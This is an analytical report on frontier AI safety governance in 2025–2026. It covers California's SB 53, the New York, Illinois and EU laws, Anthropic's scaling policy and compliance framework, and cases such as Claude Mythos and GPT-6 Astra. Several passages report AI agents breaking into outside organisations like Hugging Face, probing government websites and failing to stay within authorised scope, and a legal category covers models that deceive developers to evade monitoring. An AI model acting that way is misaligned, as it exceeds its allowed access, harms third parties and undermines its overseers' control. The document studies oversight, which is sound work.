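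These studies also don't test whether companies with higher scores later have fewer serious failures. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) reported a persistent gap between published frameworks and actual safety practices across the industry. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) also warns business readers that the institute's grades don't certify how safely a particular model will perform.

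Anthropic ranked first on most of these scorecards, but graders working from public documents could not have found the eleven-month gap in its classifiers.

The scores would be hard to test against real failures, because the companies themselves disclose many of those failures. Anthropic's record includes the classifier gap because the company looked for such problems and published what it found. A company that never looked would have a cleaner record. Until someone other than the developers counts the failures, comparing scores with incidents could easily make the more open companies appear less safe.

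## How laws have turned voluntary documents into duties

These scorecards depend on what companies choose to publish, and until 2026 a developer in the United States could publish nothing. California ended that option for the largest developers on 1 January 2026. New York, Illinois and the European Union have similar laws. All of these laws build on documents that companies were already writing, the scaling policy and the system card.

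The American laws let companies decide most of what goes into their safety frameworks. California requires a developer to write its own framework, publish it and follow it, whereas an ordinary safety law sets a limit, such as how much lead a factory may release, and penalises anyone who exceeds it. Suppose one company promises not to release a model until outside experts have tested whether it helps with biological weapons, while another promises only to consider such a test. If both release a model without the test, only the first has broken the law, provided the second considered testing.

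### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025. The act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. A developer that uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 3 × 10²⁵ to fine-tune it is therefore covered, because the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶.

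Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Smaller developers must still publish basic facts about each model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the act's civil penalties do not apply to them.

The act requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company approaches ten matters, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models internally. It doesn't specify where a threshold should lie or how much risk is too much. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new text and its reasons, which is looser than Anthropic's own rule of publishing by the day a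 change takes effect.

The framework only has to deal with catastrophic risk, which the act defines narrowly. The danger must be that a model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
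- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Automated AI research isn't on the list, although Anthropic gives it special weight. METR found that Anthropic's public report understated how fast the company's research was accelerating, a fault that SB 53 may therefore not cover at all.

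A large developer must publish a report by the time it releases a new model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. A system card counts if it contains this information. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The public can't obtain these summaries, because the act exempts them from the state's public records law.

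Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and large developers may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time are exempt. Developers can redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe the kind of information they removed and why, and keep the original for five years.

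The act also protects employees who work on these risks. They can report a violation or a serious danger to the Attorney General, and a large developer must give them an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates on how it is handling their report. This may be the most useful provision, because the state has no inspectors inside the companies and needs someone to tell it when a company isn't following its framework.

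Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to a California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysis that lists the late changes. Lawmakers also added the good-faith exemption, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and narrowed some kinds of critical incident to those that cause actual harm. The committee's previous analysis describes independent audits that would have started in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow, but the final act doesn't require any. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lawmakers weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

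### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copy most of their definitions from California. The European Union's AI Act works differently, with a voluntary Code of Practice that companies can use to show they comply.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
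|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Computing operations used in training | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁵ creates a presumption of systemic risk |
| Who receives the report on a new model | The public | The public | The public | The EU's AI Office |
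| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Independent check | The company describes its use of outsiders | The company describes its use of outsiders | Yearly audit of compliance | Outside evaluation of models, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
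| Who enforces it | Attorney General | Attorney General and a new state office | Attorney General | European Commission |

New York's law requires a company's framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles the same ten matters. That phrase, which California's act lacks, could make it harder to comply with a page of generalities. New York's law also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write rules and consider requiring more reports than the statute lists, so the state could tighten its demands without passing another law.

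New York kept that power when it revised the law, though the revision otherwise brought the law closer to California's. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025, she objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the replacement on 27 March 2026. It dropped the original's requirement for a yearly independent audit, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes.

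Illinois then enacted the audit requirement that California and New York had both dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it complied with the law's requirements on frameworks and reports. One of those requirements is that developers follow their own frameworks, so the auditor has to compare what the company promised with what it did. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to independent verification.

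Under the audit rules, neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have access to all material reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of published documents, though the company can make the auditor read them on its premises and forbid note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State authorities also get a redacted copy.

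The company still chooses and pays its auditor, as it would for its accounts. The auditor also needs access to people with technical expertise in frontier safety, and few organisations have such people. METR is an obvious candidate, but AI companies give it free use of their models, and the act doesn't settle whether that counts as a financial interest. The auditor also doesn't have to judge whether a framework is any good.

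Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have effectively created a national standard, because developers will operate their models in those states as well as everywhere else. This seems right for disclosure, since a company gains little from writing a separate system card for other states.

The EU's AI Act goes further than the state laws by requiring companies to reduce risks as well as describe them. A developer whose model poses "systemic risk" must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Safety and Security chapter of the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) sets out these duties in more detail. A company that signs it agrees to write a framework with risk tiers, decide whether a model's risk is acceptable after allowing a margin for error, and go ahead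 only if it is. The Code lists four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

Before selling the model in Europe, the company normally gives the AI Office, part of the European Commission, a Model Report explaining the tests, the safeguards and the company's reasons for considering the risk acceptable. The Code calls for outside evaluators unless the company can't find qualified ones or can show that the model is similar to one already found safe. Unlike a system card, a Model Report is mainly for the regulator. The company only has to publish a summary where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, so European officials may know much more than the public does. Mistral AI signed the Code but had no public safety framework at the end of 2025, so it may have an unpublished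 one.

Signing the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is optional. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Companies that don't sign must still obey the AI Act and find another way to show that they do. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and impose fines. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million for a single violation.

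### Anthropic's two frameworks

System cards now also serve as legal reports. Some internal procedures at Anthropic, including its reporting channels for staff and its rule on disclosing redactions, also resemble duties in SB 53, although the company may have adopted them for other reasons.

In December 2025, Anthropic published a *Frontier Compliance Framework* for California's SB 53 and other regulation. California can enforce this framework but not the RSP, which Anthropic said would remain its voluntary policy. The two documents overlap, but each covers matters the other leaves out.

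| | Frontier Compliance Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Meeting legal requirements | Stating what Anthropic thinks good practice should be |
| Dangers | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sabotage by AI and loss of control | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI; automated AI research |
| Main contents | Tiers of capability, safeguards, security of the weights, response to incidents | Risk Reports, the Roadmap, recommendations to the industry, conditional duties to delay |
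| If Anthropic breaks it | The Attorney General can seek a penalty | Criticism, and possibly action by the board or the Trust |

The dangers in the compliance framework closely follow the legal definition of catastrophic risk, which is why it covers cyberattacks although the RSP has no threshold for them. This also explains much of the criticism that the framework commits Anthropic to less than the RSP does. If Anthropic delivered a Risk Report two months late, or went ahead with a model when the RSP's appendix called for a delay, it would be breaking a promise that the law doesn't require it to make. Readers who have heard that SB 53 makes safety policies binding could easily assume that this includes the RSP, Anthropic's best-known policy, but it doesn't.

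The separation has a reasonable defence. Anthropic amended the RSP four times in five months, and a company that could be sued over every sentence would probably experiment less and promise less. A voluntary document can also include goals that the company may miss.

The two documents may be less legally separate than Anthropic intends. SB 53 defines a framework by its function, as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and parts of the RSP fit that description. It is unclear whether a court would let a company choose which of its documents the definition covers. The ban on misleading statements is broader. If Anthropic falsely claimed to have followed the RSP's rules on biological weapons, the Attorney General could argue that it had misled people about its management of catastrophic risk, even if the RSP did not count as a framework.

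### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the act took effect and concerned OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, released in early February 2026. In the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, OpenAI treated the model as having High capability in cybersecurity, the first time it had done so at a launch. It did this as a precaution, saying it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold.

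OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber capability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI didn't appear to have put those safeguards in place. If it hadn't, OpenAI had failed to follow its own framework, which SB 53 prohibits.

In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the safeguards are necessary only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI had concluded from indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify the meaning in the system card.

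The Midas Project answered that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked such autonomy, because an older and weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It added that the company should have resolved any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

OpenAI's reading makes some practical sense. A model that is good at hacking but loses track of its work after an hour is less likely to escape supervision than one that can pursue a plan for days. But on this reading, a mandatory safeguard depends on long-range autonomy, and OpenAI's framework neither sets a threshold for that ability nor says how to measure it. OpenAI admits that it has no definitive test, so an outsider could hardly ever show that a model had met the condition.

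California hasn't publicly resolved the allegation, and the Attorney General's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. No court has decided how to read an ambiguous safety framework, or whether a company can use a system card to explain what its framework meant.

### Enforcement so far

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was much more serious, but an official from the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The public learned the details from OpenAI and outside investigators.

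California's AI safety act defines four categories of critical safety incident. Three require death or injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk that has actually occurred. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour. A developer therefore doesn't have to tell the state when its AI system breaks into another company's computers, provided nobody gets hurt and the damage stays below $1 billion. A late amendment that limited some categories to actual harm may have contributed to this gap. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the act, calls the omission a mistake.

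OpenAI then asked for a stricter law. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, notes that the company had opposed the act. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The Hugging Face attack closely fits that description. OpenAI had already begun to strengthen its own monitoring, so it would need to do relatively little more to comply, and its competitors would be bound too, but the proposal would still close a real gap in the law.

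At the end of September, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), describes a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident and a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving OpenAI's models. It refers to California's laws in general and doesn't name SB 53, so any case could rest on a different statute. OpenAI said it looked forward to providing the information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Cheng's *Rob Bonta* (2026) reports Bonta's statement that his office is looking "very closely" at Anthropic as well as OpenAI.

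California does not appear to have publicly sought a penalty under SB 53, nor does the European Commission appear to have fined a developer under its rules for general-purpose models. This is not surprising so soon after the powers took effect, but developers don't yet know how strictly authorities will interpret their promises. A subpoena at least forces a company to answer questions that it could ignore if they came from a journalist or a scorecard team.

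### Does legal force strengthen promises or shrink them?

A promise is more credible if the company doesn't control the consequences of breaking it. A company that skips a test under a voluntary policy can explain itself in a blog post, but under SB 53 an employee can report the omission with legal protection and the Attorney General can go to court. The law also covers large companies that would not have written a framework voluntarily. California's legislature gave this as one of its reasons, finding that some developers' reporting was too inconsistent to protect the public.

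However, a company that chooses its own duties has a reason to choose easy ones. A company that promises to test every model for ten days could be sued if it tests for nine, but one that promises only "appropriate testing" faces little legal risk. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 sets a very low floor, since a company can adopt whatever plan it likes and change it as needed. SB 53 allows a company to replace a strong promise with a weak one if it publishes a justification, so the threat of a lawsuit makes a promise credible only until the company amends it.

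The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows how the law could discourage caution. OpenAI faced the accusation because it had rated the model High without conclusive evidence. If it had waited for proof, the clause on misalignment would not have applied. A company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that precautionary ratings create legal risk, even though a safety policy should encourage them.

These laws could also make companies less honest about their failures. Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, at least part of which presumably fell in 2026. The good-faith exemption in SB 53 covers statements, not failures to comply with a framework. If Anthropic promised in its compliance framework that those classifiers would work, its disclosure might have been evidence against the company. Nothing suggests that California has taken this view, and penalising a company for finding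 and reporting its own error would be a poor use of the law. Reducing penalties for companies that promptly disclose their failures would give them less reason to fear doing so.

The fines are too small to explain much about why developers do or don't comply. The smallest company that counts as large earns about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than a day's revenue. Delaying a major model by a week would cost most developers far more. The act doesn't specify whether a breach that lasts for months counts as one violation or many, so the total could be higher. Even so, investigations, court orders to hand over documents and bad publicity are probably greater deterrents than the fines.

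Not every weaker promise can be blamed on the law. Anthropic dropped its unconditional pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but it had already moved its legal obligations into the compliance framework, and the other reasons it gave explain the wording of the new policy better than the law does. The law's clearest effect so far is that there are now two documents, a policy and a compliance framework, instead of one.

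Regulators can limit companies' incentive to promise little by setting a minimum standard. The EU does this through the AI Act's duty to mitigate risks, and New York's new office could partly do it by making rules. Setting a minimum requires officials who can judge whether a safeguard is adequate. California avoided having to make that judgement by letting companies write their own frameworks.

### Federal pre-emption and the White House accord

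Federal law could override all three state laws. By its own terms, SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it. President Trump signed an executive order against state regulation of AI in December 2025, and New York's governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act a few days later, according to National Law Review. An executive order can direct federal agencies to sue states or withhold money, but it can't repeal a state law. Overriding one would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. California Attorney General Rob Bonta opposes pre-emption but has joined attorneys general of both parties in asking Congress to regulate large AI models and their developers.

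The states have also prepared for a federal law that complements theirs. California and New York can let a company satisfy their incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent federal standard. Illinois can accept a federal substitute for its whole act, but only if it includes independent audits at least roughly as demanding as the state's own.

The main federal step in the autumn of 2026 was voluntary. On 29 September, leaders of OpenAI, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google signed an accord on "super intelligence" with Trump at the White House. CBS News reports that the document, a self-described statement of principles, commits the companies to "robust internal controls". It also provides for an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The government can't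 enforce any of this in court. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, the companies' American commitments would again be voluntary, and EU law would be the strongest legal check on the companies.

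## Whether scaling policies have changed developers' decisions

A law that makes companies follow their own policies achieves little if the policies only describe what the companies would do anyway. Developers with scaling policies have added safeguards, limited releases and stopped training runs, and they often cite the policy when they do. It is harder to show that the policy caused the decision, because a company worried enough about a danger to write a policy on it might have acted without one.

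### What would count as evidence

A decision is good evidence that a policy matters if it meets three conditions:

1. A clause that was already in the policy applied to the situation.
2. The company bore a real cost by following it.
3. The company would probably have acted differently without the policy.

Nobody can observe what a company would have done without its scaling policy, but indirect evidence can suggest whether the policy changed a decision. One clue is whether the company's action matches the policy's details, including those that caution alone wouldn't explain. Another is how the company treats a similar danger that the policy doesn't cover. Other clues are what rivals without such a rule did and whether the company tried to loosen the rule before having to obey it, since few companies bother to amend a rule that doesn't constrain them.

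The presence of safeguards is weak evidence that a scaling policy changed a developer's decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the same companies would add safeguards to a borderline model 90% of the time with a policy and 60% of the time without one. If a policy never makes a company less careful, it caused the safeguards in only a third of the cases where they appear ((90 − 60) ÷ 90). In the other two thirds, the company would have added them anyway and could truthfully say that it had followed its policy.

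No controlled comparison exists to settle whether scaling policies have changed developers' decisions. Only about a dozen companies have such policies, and they adopted them voluntarily. Most companies without one build less capable models, so they seldom face the decisions that the policies' thresholds are meant to govern. Comparing a company before and after it adopted a policy doesn't work well either, because over the same years models became much more dangerous and governments, journalists and customers began paying more attention.

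The public record is also incomplete. A company will usually announce a costly precaution, which makes it look responsible. But it may never mention a training run it decided against because the safeguards would have been too expensive, even though that could be the policy's largest effect.

### ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first used its ASL-3 safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. According to its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it did so because the model clearly outperformed its predecessor on some proxy tests for weapons work. Some outside testers also said the model behaved in a qualitatively different way from any they had tested before. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make such weapons.

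Anthropic called the step precautionary, but the clause was stricter than that word suggests. As Anthropic explained at the time, the policy required stronger safeguards unless the company had found that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. If Anthropic couldn't rule out the danger, it presumably hadn't made that finding, so it probably had to apply ASL-3 or hold the model back.

The label could still matter for other promises. A reader commenting on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asked how the company distinguishes a model that has reached the level from one it only treats as having reached it, and whether the provisional wording meant that it hadn't technically broken an earlier commitment. A company that never decides whether a model has reached the level can take credit for caution while avoiding any duties that apply only to models that have.

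Anthropic added classifiers, which at first covered only biological weapons, and paid outsiders to find jailbreaks. It also put in place more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people authorise access to the model weights and a limit on how fast data could leave the systems that held them. Because a large model's weights take up so much space, this limit gives the company more time to notice a theft.

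Anthropic expected only moderate extra computing costs, but it knew that the classifiers would block some legitimate questions. The commercial cost seems to have grown since. In an autumn 2026 reply to critics, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei wrote that biologists joke about how restrictive the filters are and that competitors advertise looser ones to win business from Anthropic. He has an interest in stressing the sacrifice, but customers could easily contradict him if the filters caused no trouble.

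Anthropic might have taken these measures without the policy. Amodei's reply gives this explanation some support, because he justifies the filters by citing worrying results in uplift trials and misuse attempts that the company had blocked, and does not mention any duty under the policy. Anthropic also released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, without ASL-3 safeguards after finding that it did not approach the threshold. That decision fits the policy, but a company acting only on its own judgement would also have concentrated its safeguards on the more dangerous model.

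Anthropic's security work is better evidence that its policy changed its decisions. A company that only wanted to stop novices from getting help with pathogens could have released the model with filters and improved its protection against theft later, but the ASL-3 standard required both at once. Anthropic decided to prepare after the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came closer to the threshold, so the policy seems to have set something like a deadline for its engineers. In the month the standard took effect, Anthropic amended it to exclude sophisticated insiders from the threats it had to protect against, which would have been pointless if nobody at the company felt bound by it.

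Williams and Freund describe another, unwelcome sign that the old policy had force. It gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. A rule that influences decisions can therefore distort the judgements that trigger it. Anthropic resisted that incentive with Opus 4 and acted on uncertain evidence, but the next level of safeguards would have cost far more, and Anthropic dropped the pause commitment before it had to decide whether a model required them.

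### "High" biology safeguards for ChatGPT agent

Two months later OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a product that can browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* notes that this was the first release OpenAI treated as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misuse before it releases such a model.

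The test results in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) did not force this conclusion.

| Test | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ten very hard biology questions that depend on searching the literature | 4 correct | 1.5 on average for OpenAI's earlier model o3 |
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | No better than earlier models | All the models beat the human average of 40% |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Below the expert median | The median of 19 scientists with PhDs was 42% |
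| Trials by seven biosecurity experts | About 7.7 out of 10 for success on their tasks | Wrong details could still cost a semi-experienced attacker months |

OpenAI reasoned that its earlier models had already been close to the threshold and that several small improvements could together push a model over it, although a company that wanted to avoid the rating could have used these results to justify doing so. The framework's fixed 2021 baseline probably mattered here, because someone comparing the product only with o3 could have called it a modest update.

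According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI made the product refuse more requests and added systems to flag suspicious ones for expert review. These measures take staff time and inconvenience some biologists. But OpenAI released the product when it announced the rating, so the safeguards apparently didn't delay it long. The burden of the security half of the requirement is even harder to judge. A critic objects in *ChatGPT Agent* that OpenAI's High security standard is so vague that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim to have met it.

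OpenAI would probably have added some safeguards without the framework. Fortune quotes a staff member who believed that releasing the product without them would have been "deeply irresponsible", and people who believe that may insist on safeguards even if no rule requires them. Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, had also just activated ASL-3, so OpenAI would have looked careless by comparison if it had added none.

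OpenAI set out its preparations in June 2025, a month before it released ChatGPT agent, as its models approached the biology threshold. The company seems to have used the threshold to decide when to start building safeguards. It did not activate the equivalent safeguards for cybersecurity, where ChatGPT agent performed about as well as o3 and stayed below the High threshold. The framework therefore probably shaped the timing and content of the safeguards, but staff and competitors may have had more influence on the decision to have any.

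### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would not sell to the general public. The model could find unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploit them without human guidance. Anthropic gave it to a small number of partners so that they could repair their software first.

Anthropic stated in a footnote to the system card that its decision not to release the model to everyone "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements", although it looks like the kind of restraint that scaling policies were meant to produce. The policy had no threshold for cyberattacks. When Anthropic assessed the dangers that the policy did cover, it concluded that catastrophic risk remained low, and that the risk from novel weapons would stay low even if anyone could use the model. The policy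 would therefore have allowed Anthropic to release the model to everyone, even though Anthropic considered that too dangerous.

The restriction probably cost Anthropic a lot. The company gave its own staff an early version on 24 February, after a day-long alignment review, which was also a new precaution. The public could not use a model of that class until 9 June, fifteen weeks later. Amodei says that releasing the model to everyone would have made much more economic sense, and that the company likely gave up a good part of its several-month lead. That is his own estimate, and a restricted release also has commercial benefits, such as close relationships with large customers and a great deal of publicity. But those benefits probably don't make up for selling to only a few partners.

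Companies were withholding models before scaling policies existed. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos* compares the decision to withhold Mythos with OpenAI's initial refusal to release GPT-2, a 2019 language model that turned out to be harmless. The danger from Mythos was much more concrete. If it had been released, anyone with a credit card could have used it to attack nearly all the world's important software. A company would have had ethical, legal and commercial reasons not to release it even without a scaling policy.

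The Mythos case therefore fails the test's first condition. Years of working under a scaling policy may have given Anthropic the testers and habits that made the decision easier, but crediting the policy on those grounds would mean crediting it with every careful thing the company does.

Governments can restrict a release as well. When Anthropic released Fable 5, the version of its next model with cyber and biology safeguards, the US government ordered restrictions within days, according to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. *AISN #76* reports that the government lifted them on 30 June and also limited access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Outsiders may therefore struggle to tell whether a limited release in 2026 reflects a company's policy, its own judgement or an instruction from the US government.

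### The "Critical" finding for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's decisions about Astra followed a clause much more closely. The evidence behind them was also less ambiguous than any in biology, because testers can safely try real cyberattacks on their own computers. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI thought the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. While working on these, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In other trials, it took control of a computer after the browser had merely opened a file.

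OpenAI slowed its work on Astra on 7 August, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by OpenAI's framework. The relevant clause required a halt to development at the Critical level.

The full halt never really took effect, however. OpenAI had only a preliminary finding in August, and announced its stricter controls the day after reaching it. By the time it confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, it had decided that its safeguards were sufficient for release. A company could also end a halt by writing down a standard, because the framework's wording is "specified", not "built", although the company would still have to reduce the risk during development.

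The main rival explanation is the Hugging Face incident, which happened less than a month before the August finding. OpenAI's statements make it possible to partly separate the two causes.

| Measure | What OpenAI links it to |
|---|---|
| Stopping models in research clusters from running code or using tools with internet access | The Hugging Face incident |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and reward | Mainly the incident, though OpenAI also mentions the early evidence on Astra |
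| Monitoring every internal use of Astra with tools, beyond training and tests | The finding of 7 August |
| The strictest security for all work with Astra | The finding of 7 August |
| Holding back the largest planned training run until 28 August | Both |
| Limiting the most advanced cyber abilities to selected testers | The Critical rating |

The extra monitoring is the clearest effect of the finding. OpenAI already monitored its strong models when they used tools in training and testing. After the finding, it extended this monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, even though Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. The attack might eventually have led to the same change, but the date and scope of the change match the finding.

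The limits on release are weaker evidence that the policy changed OpenAI's decision. Anthropic had restricted Mythos for nearly the same reason without any clause on cyberattacks, so OpenAI might well have limited release without one too. The government's earlier limits on GPT-5.6 also gave OpenAI a practical reason to be careful with a stronger model.

OpenAI wrote that securing its research systems had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused on 18 August. It also extended its monitoring to customers' use of Astra with tools, at what it calls significant compute cost. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may interrupt customers' legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

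Yet OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning, which was a short delay for a model it had put in its highest danger category. OpenAI may have worked unusually fast, or it may have judged its safeguards more generously because it had a product to release. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because the framework sets no limit on how often the safeguards can fail.

### The pauses that followed incidents

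Several of the most dramatic decisions of 2026 were pauses. Most of them followed an accident, and the company usually had no policy clause that called for stopping. The pauses are therefore weaker evidence than they first seem that scaling policies work as METR imagined in 2023.

OpenAI's first pause came immediately after its agents attacked Hugging Face. The company stopped some uses of its models, then checked each kind of work before allowing it to resume. It halted reinforcement learning on models intended for release for two weeks. OpenAI's framework already called for safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber ability, but the company had not been monitoring all training and testing in which models used tools. Because the framework had not led to that monitoring, it probably did not cause the pause. The attack is enough to explain it,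 since any company would want to stop its software from breaking into someone else's computers again.

Legal risk and public pressure probably mattered less at that stage. The incident fell below California's reporting threshold, and the Attorney General's subpoena didn't arrive until the end of September. Hugging Face could have sued whether or not OpenAI paused. Press attention was intense, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes, and may explain why OpenAI announced its changes so fully. It explains less well why the company isolated networks and rebuilt research systems, which the public would never see.

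By late September, OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models, which the Associated Press connected with incidents in which its agents had probed US government websites. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Cancelling a planned release is expensive, and the reason fits the framework's requirement for safeguards against misaligned behaviour. But a company under investigation after a summer of break-ins might also have done this out of ordinary caution. The stricter alignment tests that OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face attack went beyond the 2025 framework, so even if a written rule stopped the release, OpenAI probably adopted that rule because of the attack.

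Anthropic's pause has an even weaker connection to its policy. In an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Its models had broken into outside organisations during badly configured tests. The RSP has no cyber threshold, and the conditions under which it requires a delay weren't clearly met. Anthropic's strong reasons for stopping came from the incidents and the attention they attracted.

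Public and political pressure may have affected how Anthropic described the problem more than whether it paused. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, points out that Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as the result of misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later walked the letter back. Amodei accepts that the company could have handled this better.

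In November, Anthropic took several precautions, including delaying early training of its next model by six weeks. It did so after seeing evidence of faster research, not after a break-in. Around the same time, Anthropic reportedly found that it had met its threshold for automated research, so the policy may have helped focus attention on the problem. But Amodei presents the precautions as voluntary, and the policy did not clearly require any of them.

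These pauses also bear on Anthropic's argument for dropping its old commitment, which was that a developer that stops alone may fall behind less careful ones. OpenAI stopped an important part of its training for two weeks and still released a leading model the following month. Evidently a developer can pause briefly without falling behind, at least if it is near the front. Nobody has tested whether this holds for a pause that lasts until a safety problem is solved.

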